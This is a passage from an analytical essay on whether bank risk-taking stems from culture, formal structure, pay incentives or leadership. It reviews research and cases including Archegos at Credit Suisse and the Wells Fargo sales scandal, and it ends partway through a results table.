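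It is also debatable whether the index measures only structure. Paying a chief risk officer well is a formal decision about status, and the Macquarie scale counts the authority and status of risk managers as culture, under Valued. Sheedy and her colleagues learned very little about behaviour from asking employees whether risk managers have status, while the chief risk officer's pay and position helped Ellul and Yerramilli forecast losses. The studies measured different outcomes, so they don't prove that pay data is a better predictor than questionnaires, but anyone designing a measure of culture should probably include pay.

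Sheedy and Griffin object that a bank may hire an expensive chief risk officer just to please its regulator, and in 2014 they noted that Lehman Brothers failed despite having a high-status one. A single case like Lehman doesn't disprove an average relationship across banks. Their objection is stronger for the years since the crisis, because nearly every large bank now has a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, so an index based only on whether banks have them cannot distinguish between most large banks.

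### Banks that did badly twice

*This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2012) compared how banks' shares performed in the crisis of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed, with how the same banks' shares performed a decade later. It did not measure culture or structure directly.

Banks that lost more in the 1998 crisis also tended to lose more in the crisis that began in 2007. In NBER's *Bank Performance in 1998 Explains Performance during the Recent Crisis*, which covers some 347 banks, each percentage point of share value that a bank lost in 1998 went with a further loss of 0.66 percentage points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. A bank that had lost 30% in 1998 would on average do about 13 points a year worse in the later crisis than one that had lost 10% (20 × 0.66). These results favour the view that a bank keeps its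 way of doing business and suffers again, over the views that it learns from the first crisis or that the two crises are unrelated.

Culture may explain this pattern. Having the same chief executive in both crises did not explain it, so something else must have lasted from one to the other, and an organisation's habits can outlast the people who formed them. Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012) suggests this explanation, but acknowledges that lasting features of a bank's business model could explain the results instead of culture, or alongside it.

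The business model is the more likely explanation. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that the banks which did badly in both crises tended to rely on short-term funding, borrow heavily and grow fast. A bank that must renew its borrowing every few weeks is in trouble whenever lenders panic, whatever its staff believe about risk. Culture could still explain why a bank kept borrowing that way after 1998, if its staff took the danger for granted. But short-term money is cheap in good years, long-standing customers are hard to replace, and executives may have been paid to grow. Like culture, all of these could persist under a new chief executive.

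Persistence is therefore a poor measure of culture, because researchers attribute to culture whatever differences remain after they rule out other explanations. Persistence is still consistent with Ellul and Yerramilli's result. Banks can differ from each other for a decade, for reasons nobody has identified, and each can still become safer when its risk department gains power. Ellul and Yerramilli's finding is more useful to a director, since she can promote the risk officer but cannot change what happened at the bank in 1998.

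### Culture inferred from loans, words and records

Nguyen, Nguyen and Sila (2023), in *Does Corporate Culture Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, studied individual loans to companies and households. Banks whose culture leaned towards aggressive competition approved more applications, lent to weaker borrowers and attached fewer covenants, the conditions that protect a lender if the borrower's finances deteriorate. These banks later lost more on their loans. Banks whose culture emphasised control and safety did the opposite.

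The detail about loans shows what the competitive banks did differently, which makes this more convincing than a correlation between culture and losses alone. Nguyen and colleagues also report that differences in business model and chief executives' pay cannot explain their findings, which counts against two of the rival explanations for persistence.

The remaining doubt is whether measures of culture also pick up structure. A bank that emphasises control may simply have a lot of controls, including a credit department that can refuse a loan. Researchers who infer culture from text usually count words in documents such as annual reports, and those words can describe a bank's departments as easily as its beliefs. The documents also present espoused values, in wording approved by lawyers. Banks would use words such as "prudent" more often if they learned that they were being scored on them.

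Research at the Bank of England avoids that weakness by using evidence that banks did not write to measure culture. In *Organisational culture and bank risk*, Suss, Bholat and colleagues (2021) combined 20 indicators from six sources, including cases of internal fraud, customer complaints and the quality of banks' regulatory returns. They did so because they considered staff surveys "unreliable", according to O'Connor in *Efficacy of staff surveys for measuring culture questioned*. O'Connor adds that they found no overall improvement in the culture of British banks between 2014 and 2020, even though those banks were running culture programmes at the time.

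*Quantifying culture and its implications for bank riskiness*, a 2021 summary by the same team (Suss, Bholat and colleagues), reports that a bank whose culture score is two standard deviations below average has a 50% higher risk of failure. If an average bank had a 1% chance of failing in some period, this bank would have a 1.5% chance. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one bank in 44 scores that low.

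Suss and colleagues describe the link as an association, and their indicators would hardly support a stronger claim. A bank with poor computer systems may send in sloppy returns, annoy its customers and misjudge its own risks, all without any fault in its culture. Fraud figures are also hard to interpret, because a bank with a good fraud team finds more fraud. Even if these records predict failure very well, they might be of little use in deciding whether to work on beliefs or on systems.

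A proper comparison would need separate measures of culture and structure, taken in the same banks before a crisis. The measures would also have to be about equally accurate, because a careful measure of structure will predict risk-taking better than a crude measure of culture even if culture matters more.

### Are bankers dishonest when they think about banking?

In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2014, Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal used random assignment, which none of the studies above could. They reminded some employees of a bank, chosen at random, of their job. They then asked all the participants to toss a coin in private and report the results, with money at stake.

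Researchers can detect cheating from the group's total this way, but they can't tell which individuals cheated. Suppose 100 people each report ten tosses. Honest reports would contain about 500 winning tosses, and chance alone would push the number above 530 less than 3% of the time. A total of 580 would mean that many people had lied.

The bank employees who had thought about their job cheated more than those who had not. The second group showed no sign of significant cheating, which, as Maréchal told Inverse, suggests that "people who are bankers are not particularly dishonest". Thinking about their job had no such effect on people in other professions. Scientific American's *Banking Culture Encourages Dishonesty* attributes the effect to culture in its title. The experiment does show that something about the job made a difference, but reminding people that they work at a bank may also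 remind them of bonuses, or of what the public thinks of bankers.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, tried the experiment elsewhere. They approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. When reminded of their work, neither the 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East nor the 620 of a bank in Asia showed significant dishonesty as a group. Rahwan and colleagues advised policymakers to be careful about applying the 2014 result to other populations.

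Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less willing to let researchers in. They added that the bank they had studied was involved in trading and investment while the two new ones were commercial, and that the procedures differed. The reply is reasonable, especially since 25 of the 27 banks approached refused. But it also limits the original claim, because if banks differ too much for two commercial banks to test a finding about a trading bank, then a finding from one trading bank is only weak evidence about banking in general.

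The experiments make it plausible that an occupation's norms can affect whether people report honestly when nobody can check, and LIBOR depended on roughly that kind of honesty. The experiments do not help compare culture with structure, because neither team measured the banks' controls or followed their losses.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, defaulted in March 2021. Hetzner (2021) puts its banks' losses at $10 billion and attributes just over half of that to Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse had financed Archegos's bets through its prime brokerage, the business that lends to hedge funds and similar investors.

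Credit Suisse's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate the bank's $5.5 billion loss on Archegos. The report, which Credit Suisse (2021) published that July, rests on more than 80 interviews. According to finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Says Archegos Risks Not Properly Escalated* (2021), the investigators found no ill intent.

The first line of defence was the prime brokerage, which had two heads who each thought the other was running the relevant business, according to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse's Archegos disaster*. The brokerage feared losing the client more than it feared the risks the client brought. It also reduced the margin it demanded, the deposit that protects a bank when a client's bets go wrong.

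Credit Suisse's second line knew there was a problem with Archegos. According to The TRADE's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse*, Archegos frequently exceeded the limits on how much the bank could stand to lose from it, and the risk divisions repeatedly failed to act effectively on the breaches. One remedy was "dynamic" margining, under which a client's deposit rises as its positions become riskier, but nobody gave it high priority. Hetzner writes that senior managers did not know how exposed the bank was until Archegos collapsed.

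The limits therefore showed that the exposure was too large, but every step that should have followed failed.

Part of that failure was structural, because the business had two heads and no clear owner, and a client could break its limit again and again. Credit Suisse could have had a rule that blocked further lending after, say, ten days over the limit unless a named member of the executive board signed an exemption. That would have either stopped the lending or brought it to the executive board's attention, without requiring great courage from anyone in the risk department.

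But the brokerage had already agreed to reduce its own protection to keep a client happy. The same people would surely have asked for the exemption, and someone would have had to refuse them. A braver risk officer would still have faced the two heads who each thought the other was responsible. This seems to have been a failure of both culture and structure, though the structural faults were much easier to fix. Paul, Weiss blamed "management and controls", and its recommendations included a culture of "Responsibility, Accountability, and Respect for Controls".

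Hindsight may have biased the investigation, and the bank paid for it. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* advises readers to treat such reports with some scepticism, though it adds that British and American regulators also sharply criticised the bank.

An index of the bank's formal arrangements would have recorded a risk department and a set of limits, which would have given no warning. A survey of the prime brokerage and its risk officers might have found that people there excused breaches, which the Avoidance score is meant to measure, if they had answered candidly. This favours surveys, but a count of the days Archegos had been over its limits would have given the same warning sooner and without depending on candid answers.

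Researchers seem to have underused the evidence from the other banks that lent to the same client before it collapsed. Nomura lost nearly $3 billion, and the rest lost roughly $1.5 billion between them. Some may have lost less only because they lent less. Among those that lent heavily and escaped large losses, a researcher could check which had insisted on a larger deposit under a fixed rule, and which had much the same rules as Credit Suisse but a risk officer who enforced them.

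## How much of what is blamed on culture is caused by incentives?

Incentives cause a good deal of what is blamed on culture. When researchers changed only how loan officers were paid, the officers approved different loans and even judged the loans' risk differently. Incentives explain less well why misconduct lasts. At Wells Fargo, sales targets pushed employees to open accounts that customers had not agreed to, but the practice survived for years because managers tolerated it and kept bad news from people who could have stopped it.

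According to the incentives explanation, people take the risks they are paid to take, and "culture" is a name for the result. Suppose a bond trader keeps 10% of any profit he makes and pays nothing towards losses. He finds a trade with an even chance of making $10 million or losing $12 million. On average the trade loses $1 million but earns him $500,000. His contract is enough to explain why he wants it. If everyone on the desk has the same contract, a visitor will probably report a reckless culture.

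To separate the two explanations, a researcher could change some people's pay and leave their colleagues and rules alone. If behaviour changes quickly, pay matters in its own right. The researcher could also compare people who have the same pay but different managers or peers. It helps to define incentives fairly narrowly, as money, promotion and the threat of dismissal. If a colleague's approval also counts as an incentive, the rival explanation covers almost everything that other people call culture. (The Financial Stability Board blurred the line from the other side by making incentives one of its four indicators of culture.)

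### Loan officers under different pay schemes

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, asked 206 loan officers from Indian banks to judge small-business loan applications. A real lender had already processed them, so the researchers knew how the loans had turned out. Each session contained four good loans, one that had defaulted and one that the lender had refused. The researchers randomly assigned the pay scheme for each session.

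The table shows the payments in rupees. A typical participant earned about 125 rupees an hour in his normal job. The last two columns show what an officer would earn from a session of six applications, counting the one he refused as bad.

| Scheme | Approve a good loan | Approve a bad loan | Decline | Approve all six | Approve only the four good ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-powered | 20 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
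| High-powered | 50 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 80 |

Under the volume bonus, an officer who sorted the applications perfectly would earn a third less than one who approved everything without reading it.

The officers approved 71% of applications under the low-powered scheme and about 8 percentage points more under the volume bonus. Under the high-powered scheme, they were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that had defaulted, though they approved nearly as many loans overall. The lender's profit rose by $149 to $176 per approved loan. A change in workplace culture cannot explain these differences, because the scheme could change from one session to the next while the officers' employers and colleagues stayed the same.

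Pay did not explain all of the officers' behaviour. Officers on the volume bonus still turned down about a fifth of applications, giving up 20 rupees each time. Cole and colleagues attribute this restraint to concern for reputation and career. Officers also differed in how carefully they worked. Under the low-powered scheme, an officer at the 75th percentile read 45% more of each file than one at the 25th, while switching to the high-powered scheme increased reading by only 23%.

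The officers also rated each applicant's credit risk, and the researchers told them that these ratings would not affect their pay or be reviewed by anyone running the experiment. Officers on the volume bonus still rated the same loans as safer. (Cole and colleagues put the largest effect at 0.16 standard deviations in one passage and 0.3 in another.) These officers may have read less carefully and missed warning signs, but the researchers found no clear drop in reading under this scheme. They may also have wanted to justify their approvals, or the bonus may have led them to believe that the loans were safer. If the last explanation is right, pay can create a sincere belief that the risks are small, which is one of the things people mean by a bad risk culture.

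*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examines a similar test on real loans at a large American bank. In 2005, the bank changed the pay of about half its small-business loan officers in New England. It cut their salaries to 80% of the previous level and added a bonus. The value of their loans had half the weight in the bonus, and the number of loans and the speed of their decisions had a quarter each. The other officers stayed on fixed salaries. The data cover more than 30,000 applications and 130 officers.

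The number of applications did not rise, although the bank had hoped that its officers would find new customers. The officers on bonuses made 31% more loans, which were 15% larger on average, and the default rate rose by 24%. The borrowers looked as good as before on paper. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers overlooked unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts that came up in an interview. The average risk rating that the officers gave did not change, so a risk department that relied on those ratings would not have noticed a problem.

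The bank still ran two personnel systems after a merger, and the new pay applied only to officers on the acquiring bank's system. The two groups were therefore not chosen at random and could have inherited different cultures. But their applications and loans had looked alike in the year before the change, so an old cultural difference probably did not cause the new defaults.

Formal controls were also in place. Officers became ineligible for the bonus if reviewers judged more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory, and a local committee that included the branch manager had to agree to each loan. The managers' careers depended on sound lending. The managers probably failed to prevent the extra defaults because they learned about the borrower mostly from the officer, who now had a reason to leave things out.

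### Pay and culture in the same experiment

*Incentives and culture in risk compliance* (Sheedy, Zhang and Tam, 2019) tested both explanations on 269 finance professionals. According to PFL Research's *Profit-first culture study*, participants considered 60 transactions, 20 of which broke a maximum-loss limit. They knew the researchers would check 20% of their transactions and penalise any breaches found.

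Compared with pay linked to expected profits, fixed pay raised the share of people who complied by as much as 25.1 percentage points and did not reduce productivity. This large effect makes sense because following a policy can mean giving up a profitable deal, as The Conversation's *Why bankers so often fail to comply with policies and regulations* explains. If the chance of a check is one in five and anyone caught also loses the gain, breaking the limit pays on average unless the penalty is more than four times the gain. On a fixed salary, there is no gain to weigh against the penalty.

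Culture mattered too, but pay partly shaped it. In a thesis on the same subject, Tam (2017) concluded that pay policy and the behaviour of managers and peers determine risk culture. Sheedy told Yun (2017), in *Profit-based incentives hurt compliance*, that when the researchers introduced profit-based pay, people complied less and the culture became less favourable to risk management.

This makes it hard to divide the blame between pay and culture. Suppose a bonus makes traders dismissive of limits, and a newcomer on a fixed salary picks up their attitude. In a survey, the newcomer's attitude would predict his breaches but his pay would not, so a consultant might recommend a culture programme even though the breaches began with the bonus. Surveys taken at one point in time, like those that Sheedy and Griffin used to compare structure with culture, can easily make the effects of pay look like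 effects of culture.

Another experiment counts against the idea that shared norms are enough to make bankers reckless. Cohn and his co-authors used the same kind of reminder as in the coin-tossing study, then set an investment task with real money. Employees of several banks took significantly less risk after the reminder. The reminder may have made them think of compliance training as easily as the trading floor, but norms that favoured gambling should have led them to take more risk.

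### Chief executives before 2008

The banks whose chief executives had the most to lose were not the safest in the financial crisis, as they should have been if bankers simply do what they are paid to do. *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found no evidence that banks did better when their chief executive's incentives were more closely aligned with those of shareholders, and some evidence that they did worse. Banks did not do worse if they paid their chief executives more in options, or a larger fraction in cash bonuses.

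The chief executives did not sell their shares in anticipation of the crisis either, and they suffered very large losses. In an earlier version of the paper, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009) also found no evidence that the executives had hedged their holdings. The World Bank's *CEO pay at banks is not to blame for the credit crisis*, which summarises the study of 95 banks, notes that the chief executives of Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns each held about $1 billion of their firm's shares in 2006. If they had expected a collapse, they would surely have sold some of them.

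Bhagat and Bolton (2011) set out the opposing hypothesis, that pay encouraged executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. This could be true even of executives who lost money in 2008, because they may have collected large bonuses and sold shares in the years before. Someone who earns $300 million from a risky strategy and then loses $500 million on paper may still be richer than if he had run a bank conservatively.

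Alignment with shareholders is also a poor guarantee of caution. Shareholders keep the profits from a successful gamble, but they cannot lose more than their stake, and creditors or taxpayers bear the rest. A chief executive who thinks like a shareholder may therefore want more risk than the public would accept. (Staff who own shares in an AI company may face a similar temptation.)

The simplest reading of the evidence is that many chief executives did not think they were gambling. A large shareholding gives a chief executive a reason to avoid a disaster he can see coming, but does little if he believes his bank is sound. The study of Indian loan officers suggests one way pay could help create that belief. Past success and colleagues who rarely disagree could also create it, and those are closer to what people usually mean by culture.

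### What happened at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) is the fullest account of the bank's sales scandal. Four of the bank's independent directors oversaw the investigation, and the law firm Shearman & Sterling conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The sales goals of the bank's branch division, the Community Bank, increasingly conflicted with the bank's written "Vision & Values".

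The division's leaders often knew their goals were unattainable. People called the goals "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked districts by sales. During one January campaign in Los Angeles, district managers in costume lined up, and each manager ran past them to a whiteboard and reported the number of sales.

Some employees opened accounts without the customer's permission. Others moved a customer's money into a new account to make the account look active. A consultant later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that may have been unauthorised. Between January 2011 and March 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for breaking its sales rules.

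Bonuses explain little of this. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Over about 60 working days, the difference comes to little more than $2 for each extra sale. The lawyers read 1,341 records of investigations into employees who had lost their jobs or resigned, and found that employees often blamed sales pressure but seldom mentioned bonuses. The directors acknowledge that these employees had some reason to present themselves as victims rather than as greedy, but the small payments make their account believable.

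Sales pressure was still largely a matter of incentives in the wider sense. After 2010 the bank tied performance ratings to sales goals, and many employees thought they could lose their jobs if they fell short. The share of new accounts that customers funded with more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the goals became harder to meet. It started to recover in 2013, when the division made its goals slightly easier, and passed 95% by 2016. The bank also watched its branches more closely after the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practices in 2013, so easier goals do not explain the whole recovery.

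Incentives explain less well why the problem was worse in some places. California and Arizona had more suspected cases of faked deposits per employee than other states. Managers there applied extreme pressure, in some cases calling branches several times a day. The division's head held up Arizona's leader as a model for other regions. Employees who moved between branches took improper techniques with them, much as Schein thought groups pass on a culture. But the West Coast also had a history of fast growth that the division's leaders were determined to continue, so its goals may have been harder to reach honestly.

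Tolerance and silence best explain why the misconduct lasted. The division set up a task force on sales violations in 2002. In 2004 an internal investigator projected 680 cases of sales manipulation for the year, up from 63 in 2000. The division's leaders kept blaming the cases on bad employees. When John Stumpf, the chief executive, learned in 2013 that the division was dismissing about 1% of its staff each year for such violations, he concluded that the other 99% were doing their jobs correctly.

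Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, tightly controlled unwelcome information. When Lisa Stevens, who led the West Coast region, discussed the sales goals with the bank's chief risk officer, Tolstedt told her to stop. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals across the division, but the presentation it received mentioned only 230.

The bank's formal structure made this silence easier to keep. Wells Fargo had long told its business heads to "run it like you own it", and the risk officer inside the Community Bank answered mainly to Tolstedt. Wells Fargo's chief risk officer depended on that officer for information and could do little more than try to persuade Tolstedt. Internal auditors checked the relevant controls and largely found them effective. Favourable surveys of employees and customers reassured Stumpf, although some branch staff had entered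 false telephone numbers to keep dissatisfied customers from being surveyed.

The leaders' beliefs also helped keep the incentives in place. Tolstedt had warned Stumpf in 2004 that paying bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble", but she credited the sales model with the division's success. One witness said she was "scared to death" that ending the January campaign would hurt sales for the whole year. A banker in Los Angeles opened a false account because of pay and targets, but he still had the same kind of target years later because the leaders believed in the model and disliked bad news.

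This source requires some caution. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls such investigations only nominally independent and notes that the proxy adviser ISS had recommended voting against all four directors. The directors had a motive to blame Tolstedt, who declined to be interviewed, rather than the board. The figures on dismissals and unused accounts are harder to slant than the judgements about who should have known.

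In 2018 the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets until the bank improved its governance and risk management. The bank also had to replace three board members (Independent Banker, *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo*, 2025). The Federal Reserve announced the end of the cap on 3 June 2025, after a third party had reviewed the improvements (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of its 2018 order the following March (Reg Report, *Fed drops 2018 Wells Fargo enforcement order*, 2026).

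The cap gave the bank's leaders a strong incentive of their own, because for seven years the bank could not expand without better controls. In Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr credits the bank's managers, its board and "strict supervision". Nobody can say how much each contributed, or whether beliefs in the branches changed. By the time the Fed lifted the cap, the bank had also abolished the sales goals, replaced the division's leaders and moved thousands of risk staff out of the business units.

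### Deferral and clawback

Deferral means a bank holds back part of a bonus for several years and can cancel it if the profits turn out to be unsound. Clawback means the bank recovers money already paid. European Union law requires banks to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks, generally for at least four years, and to have arrangements for cancelling or reclaiming bonuses. American rules require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on accounts the company later had to correct.

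The American rule might not have helped at Wells Fargo. The false accounts barely affected the average number of products per customer, which the bank boasted about. Removing every unused or suspect account would have reduced that average by at most 0.04, from about 6. A scandal can therefore harm many customers without forcing a bank to correct its financial statements.

There is little direct evidence about the effects of deferring pay, and some of it suggests that deferral weakens good incentives as well as bad ones. Cole and colleagues delayed some payments by 90 days in sessions where officers had to pay to read more of a file. With immediate payment, officers on the high-powered scheme bought about 1.2 more sections per file than those on the low-powered scheme. With delayed payment, officers on the high-powered scheme bought about half a section fewer than that same low-powered group.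 Delay also made the volume bonus less harmful, since the loans that officers approved were more profitable.

The experiment tested only the effect of waiting, because the officers' pay already depended on how the loans had turned out. Banks defer bonuses mainly to find out whether a profit was real before they pay, and that benefit could outweigh the loss of effort. The researchers also imitated a clawback by giving some officers 200 rupees that they could lose by approving bad loans. These officers seemed to read slightly more and approve slightly fewer loans, but neither difference was statistically significant.

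Wells Fargo took back more than $180 million (Wells Fargo, 2017), including $28 million from Stumpf and $47 million from Tolstedt in the final round. Stumpf had already given up about $41 million in unvested share awards. Yet in May 2015, when much of his pay was still at risk, he emailed a colleague that the problem was "not systemic". The threat of losing money may deter an executive who knows that something is wrong, but it does not make him find out, and it may even give him a reason not to look.

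### When pay overrides belief, and when belief holds

Pay is most likely to override stated beliefs when the reward comes quickly, the harm appears later or falls on someone else, and a breach is hard to detect. The New England loan officers earned their bonuses long before borrowers defaulted, and what they overlooked left little trace in the files. A statement of values then offers little protection, because people can still believe in prudence while persuading themselves that a particular loan is safe.

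A good risk climate is more likely to work when people lose little by refusing. A finance professional on a fixed salary loses nothing by declining a deal above the limit, so even a mild preference for following the rules may be enough to make them decline. Some people resist even when they have more to lose. Stevens and other regional leaders at Wells Fargo objected to the sales goals for years, although their own bonuses depended partly on sales and their superiors saw their objections as excuses.

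They kept their beliefs despite the incentives, but they could not change the goals because Tolstedt controlled both the goals and the usual route for complaints. The risk officer who is suspicious of the bond trader's profits is in the same position if the trader's manager decides the officer's bonus.

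## Do leaders set how much risk an organisation takes?

Leaders influence how much risk an organisation takes, but boards choose leaders partly for the risks they want taken, so it is hard to separate the leader's influence from the board's. Statements of values seem to change little by themselves. The best evidence that leaders' words matter comes from factories, where supervisors changed how they talked to their teams and the work became safer.

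Bank supervisors treat tone from the top as a sign of whether a risk culture is sound. The phrase combines at least three claims, each of which could be true without the others:

- Leaders differ in their appetite for risk.
- An organisation takes different risks when it gets a leader with a different appetite.
- Leaders' words change what staff do, even if pay and rules stay the same.

For example, a chief executive may love risk but have directors and lenders who let her take little of it. Another may sincerely urge caution to staff who have noticed that only the people who sell the most get promoted.

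### Executives who changed companies

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tested the popular belief that the person in charge makes the difference. They quote John Reed of Citicorp, who once credited a bank's capital, history and name but came to think "it's about the guy at the top". Using records from 1969 to 1999, they followed about 500 executives who had spent three years or more at each of at least two large American companies.

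If a company borrows heavily for as long as an executive works there, nobody can tell whether the habit is hers or the company's. But if she moves and her new employer starts to borrow more than it used to, the habit may be hers. Bertrand and Schoar's model splits a company's borrowing in a given year into roughly these parts:

borrowing = the company's usual level + the general level that year + the effect of the company's circumstances + the executive's effect + an unexplained remainder

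Bertrand and Schoar estimated large differences between executives. The gap between executives at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.16 for leverage (how much a company borrows), when the average company's leverage was 0.34. For acquisitions, the gap was 0.93 a year, more than the average company made. Executives' identities explained another 11 percentage points of the variation in acquisitions, but only 2 points of the variation in leverage. The main sample left out banks and insurers. Adding them hardly changed the results, although Bertrand and Schoar did not test investment with banks included.

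Luck could produce some of these differences. If a company happens to make many acquisitions during an executive's five years there, the model may attribute them to her preferences. Bertrand and Schoar therefore checked whether executives behaved alike in both jobs. An executive whose first company had one percentage point more leverage than expected tended to have about half a point more at the second. When they repeated the test as if each executive had joined the second company three years earlier, the connection almost disappeared. Policies had mostly changed after the executive arrived, which is hard to explain by luck.

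A change that coincides with a new executive's arrival is easier to explain by selection. A board that wants to double the size of its company will look for someone who likes acquisitions, and may wait for her to start before it buys anything. The acquisitions would begin when she arrived, even though the board had already decided on them. Bertrand and Schoar concede this possibility in a footnote. They also write that, because nobody assigns executives to companies at random, they did not hope to estimate a causal effect.

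### What boards were looking for

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tried to avoid selection effects by studying chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's policies, such as sudden death, so that the board did not choose when to appoint a successor. Policies did not change more than usual after these appointments, as they should have if every chief executive brought a personal style.

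After other departures, policies did change more than usual, especially when the company probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues take this to suggest that chief executives do affect policy, in ways the board expects when it hires them. If so, a company that takes more risk under a new chief executive may have hired her to do that.

A weakness of the study's design is that a board that loses a cautious chief executive may well look for another cautious one. Policy would then stay the same even if chief executives had complete control over it. The study counts against the idea that leaders impose unpredictable personal tastes on a company, but it does not show that policy would have stayed the same under a very different leader.

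Fee and colleagues also directly contradict Bertrand and Schoar, finding that executives do not carry a style from one employer to the next. They add that the standard statistical test for style, which Bertrand and Schoar used for their main results, is unsuitable. That criticism does not refute Bertrand and Schoar's comparison of executives' first and second jobs, which used a different method. Boards should probably treat a candidate's record elsewhere as only a clue to her appetite for risk.

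Some researchers have looked at whether leaders' risk appetite has causes that predate the job. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, compared chief executives by their exposure to natural disasters early in life. Those who had lived through fatal disasters without extreme consequences led companies that were more aggressive in borrowing, holding cash and making acquisitions, while those who had experienced the most extreme consequences led more conservative companies. According to the University of Oregon's *Building the Risk-Loving CEO*, the study covered companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, and classed an event as mild if it caused less than $10,000 of property damage and at most one death.

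A plausible explanation is that people who come through danger unharmed learn to think of it as harmless, as the engineer's colleagues may have done with failed tests.

Starting a career in a recession may also affect how much risk chief executives take later. Schoar and Zuo found that those who did so invested and borrowed less. Their companies' share prices fluctuated less, while the return on assets was similar.

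These studies are good evidence that leaders differ in their appetite for risk, since running a company cannot have caused a flood in the leader's childhood. They are weaker evidence that a leader's appetite changes the company. A cautious board may prefer cautious candidates, some of whom will be cautious because of what happened to them when they were young.

This doubt fits the finding by Fahlenbrach and his colleagues that keeping the same chief executive did not explain why some banks did badly in two crises. A new chief executive may inherit directors who want her to run the business as before.

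### Advertised values and perceived integrity

A company's published values appear to be unrelated to its performance. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, compared the values that American companies advertise with what their employees think of senior managers. The employees' opinions came from the Great Place to Work Institute, which surveys staff at more than 1,000 companies (Chicago Booth Review, 2014). Performance was stronger at companies where employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical.

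The advertised values made no difference, which is unsurprising. Guiso and colleagues found that 85% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had a section about values on their websites. When so many companies make such statements, investors and employees can learn little from them about which companies mean it. Wells Fargo had its written "Vision & Values" throughout its sales scandal.

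The result for perceived integrity is harder to interpret, since employees may think well of their managers because the company is thriving. Klein (2013), in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture*, credits the three economists with trying to remove this halo effect, but points out that it is impossible to tell from data for a single period whether integrity improves performance or the reverse.

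Performance is also a different outcome from risk. If a chief executive says she will take a risk that could bankrupt the company, and then takes it, her staff could reasonably rate her as honest even if they lose their jobs as a result. Perceived integrity may matter for risk mainly because staff are more likely to believe a leader they trust when she says she wants to hear bad news.

### Experiments on leaders' conduct

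Laboratory experiments can remove selection by choosing leaders at random. D'Adda, Darai and colleagues (2017) did this in *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?*, in which groups competed for money and could earn more by reporting dishonestly. Some leaders could address their group, and some could decide how to divide rewards. Groups with active leaders were more dishonest, especially if the leader had probably cheated in an earlier task. Leaders influenced followers more through their statements than through their control over rewards.

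The leaders' statements in the experiment were very different from advertised values, so the two findings only seem to clash. A leader in the experiment spoke to a small group about a task they were about to do, and everyone could see what she wanted. A promise of integrity on a company's website gives an employee no guidance about the particular report he is working on.

Followers can also influence leaders. Grosch, Mueller and Rau (2025) studied dishonesty among men and women leading teams, and found in a follow-up that women leaders acted dishonestly when they expected most of their team to do so. When they assigned the leadership role at random instead of letting people choose it, they found no significant difference between men's and women's responses to leadership. Companies don't choose their leaders at random, so experiments that do may give a wrong picture of the kind of person who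 seeks the job.

The most useful experiments took place at work. In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), line supervisors received weekly feedback, based on repeated interviews with their workers, on how often their conversations with those workers dealt with safety. *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) reports that the share of such conversations rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell significantly in the 18 work groups whose supervisors got feedback but did not change in the 18 comparison groups.

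In addition to the feedback, the supervisors' own managers saw the figures and told them that safety had high priority. Zohar and Luria then tried a similar method at three companies and involved senior managers as well. At an oil refinery with 121 workers and 13 supervisors, the share of conversations in the refining section that were about safety rose from about 35% to 50% during the three months of feedback, then kept rising and levelled off at about 70%. Observers also recorded safer behaviour, but Zohar and Luria compared the workers with their own earlier record, so other changes at the plant could have contributed.

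*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) reports a cleaner test at a factory that made large metal structures. The researchers randomly divided 26 supervisors into two equal groups. Students telephoned seven to nine workers from each team and asked what had seemed important to the supervisor in their last conversation. Supervisors in one group then had two private sessions, six weeks apart, in which they saw the results and set goals. Management did not see individual scores, so supervisors had less reason to change just to please their managers.

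| Average score | Feedback group, before | Feedback group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
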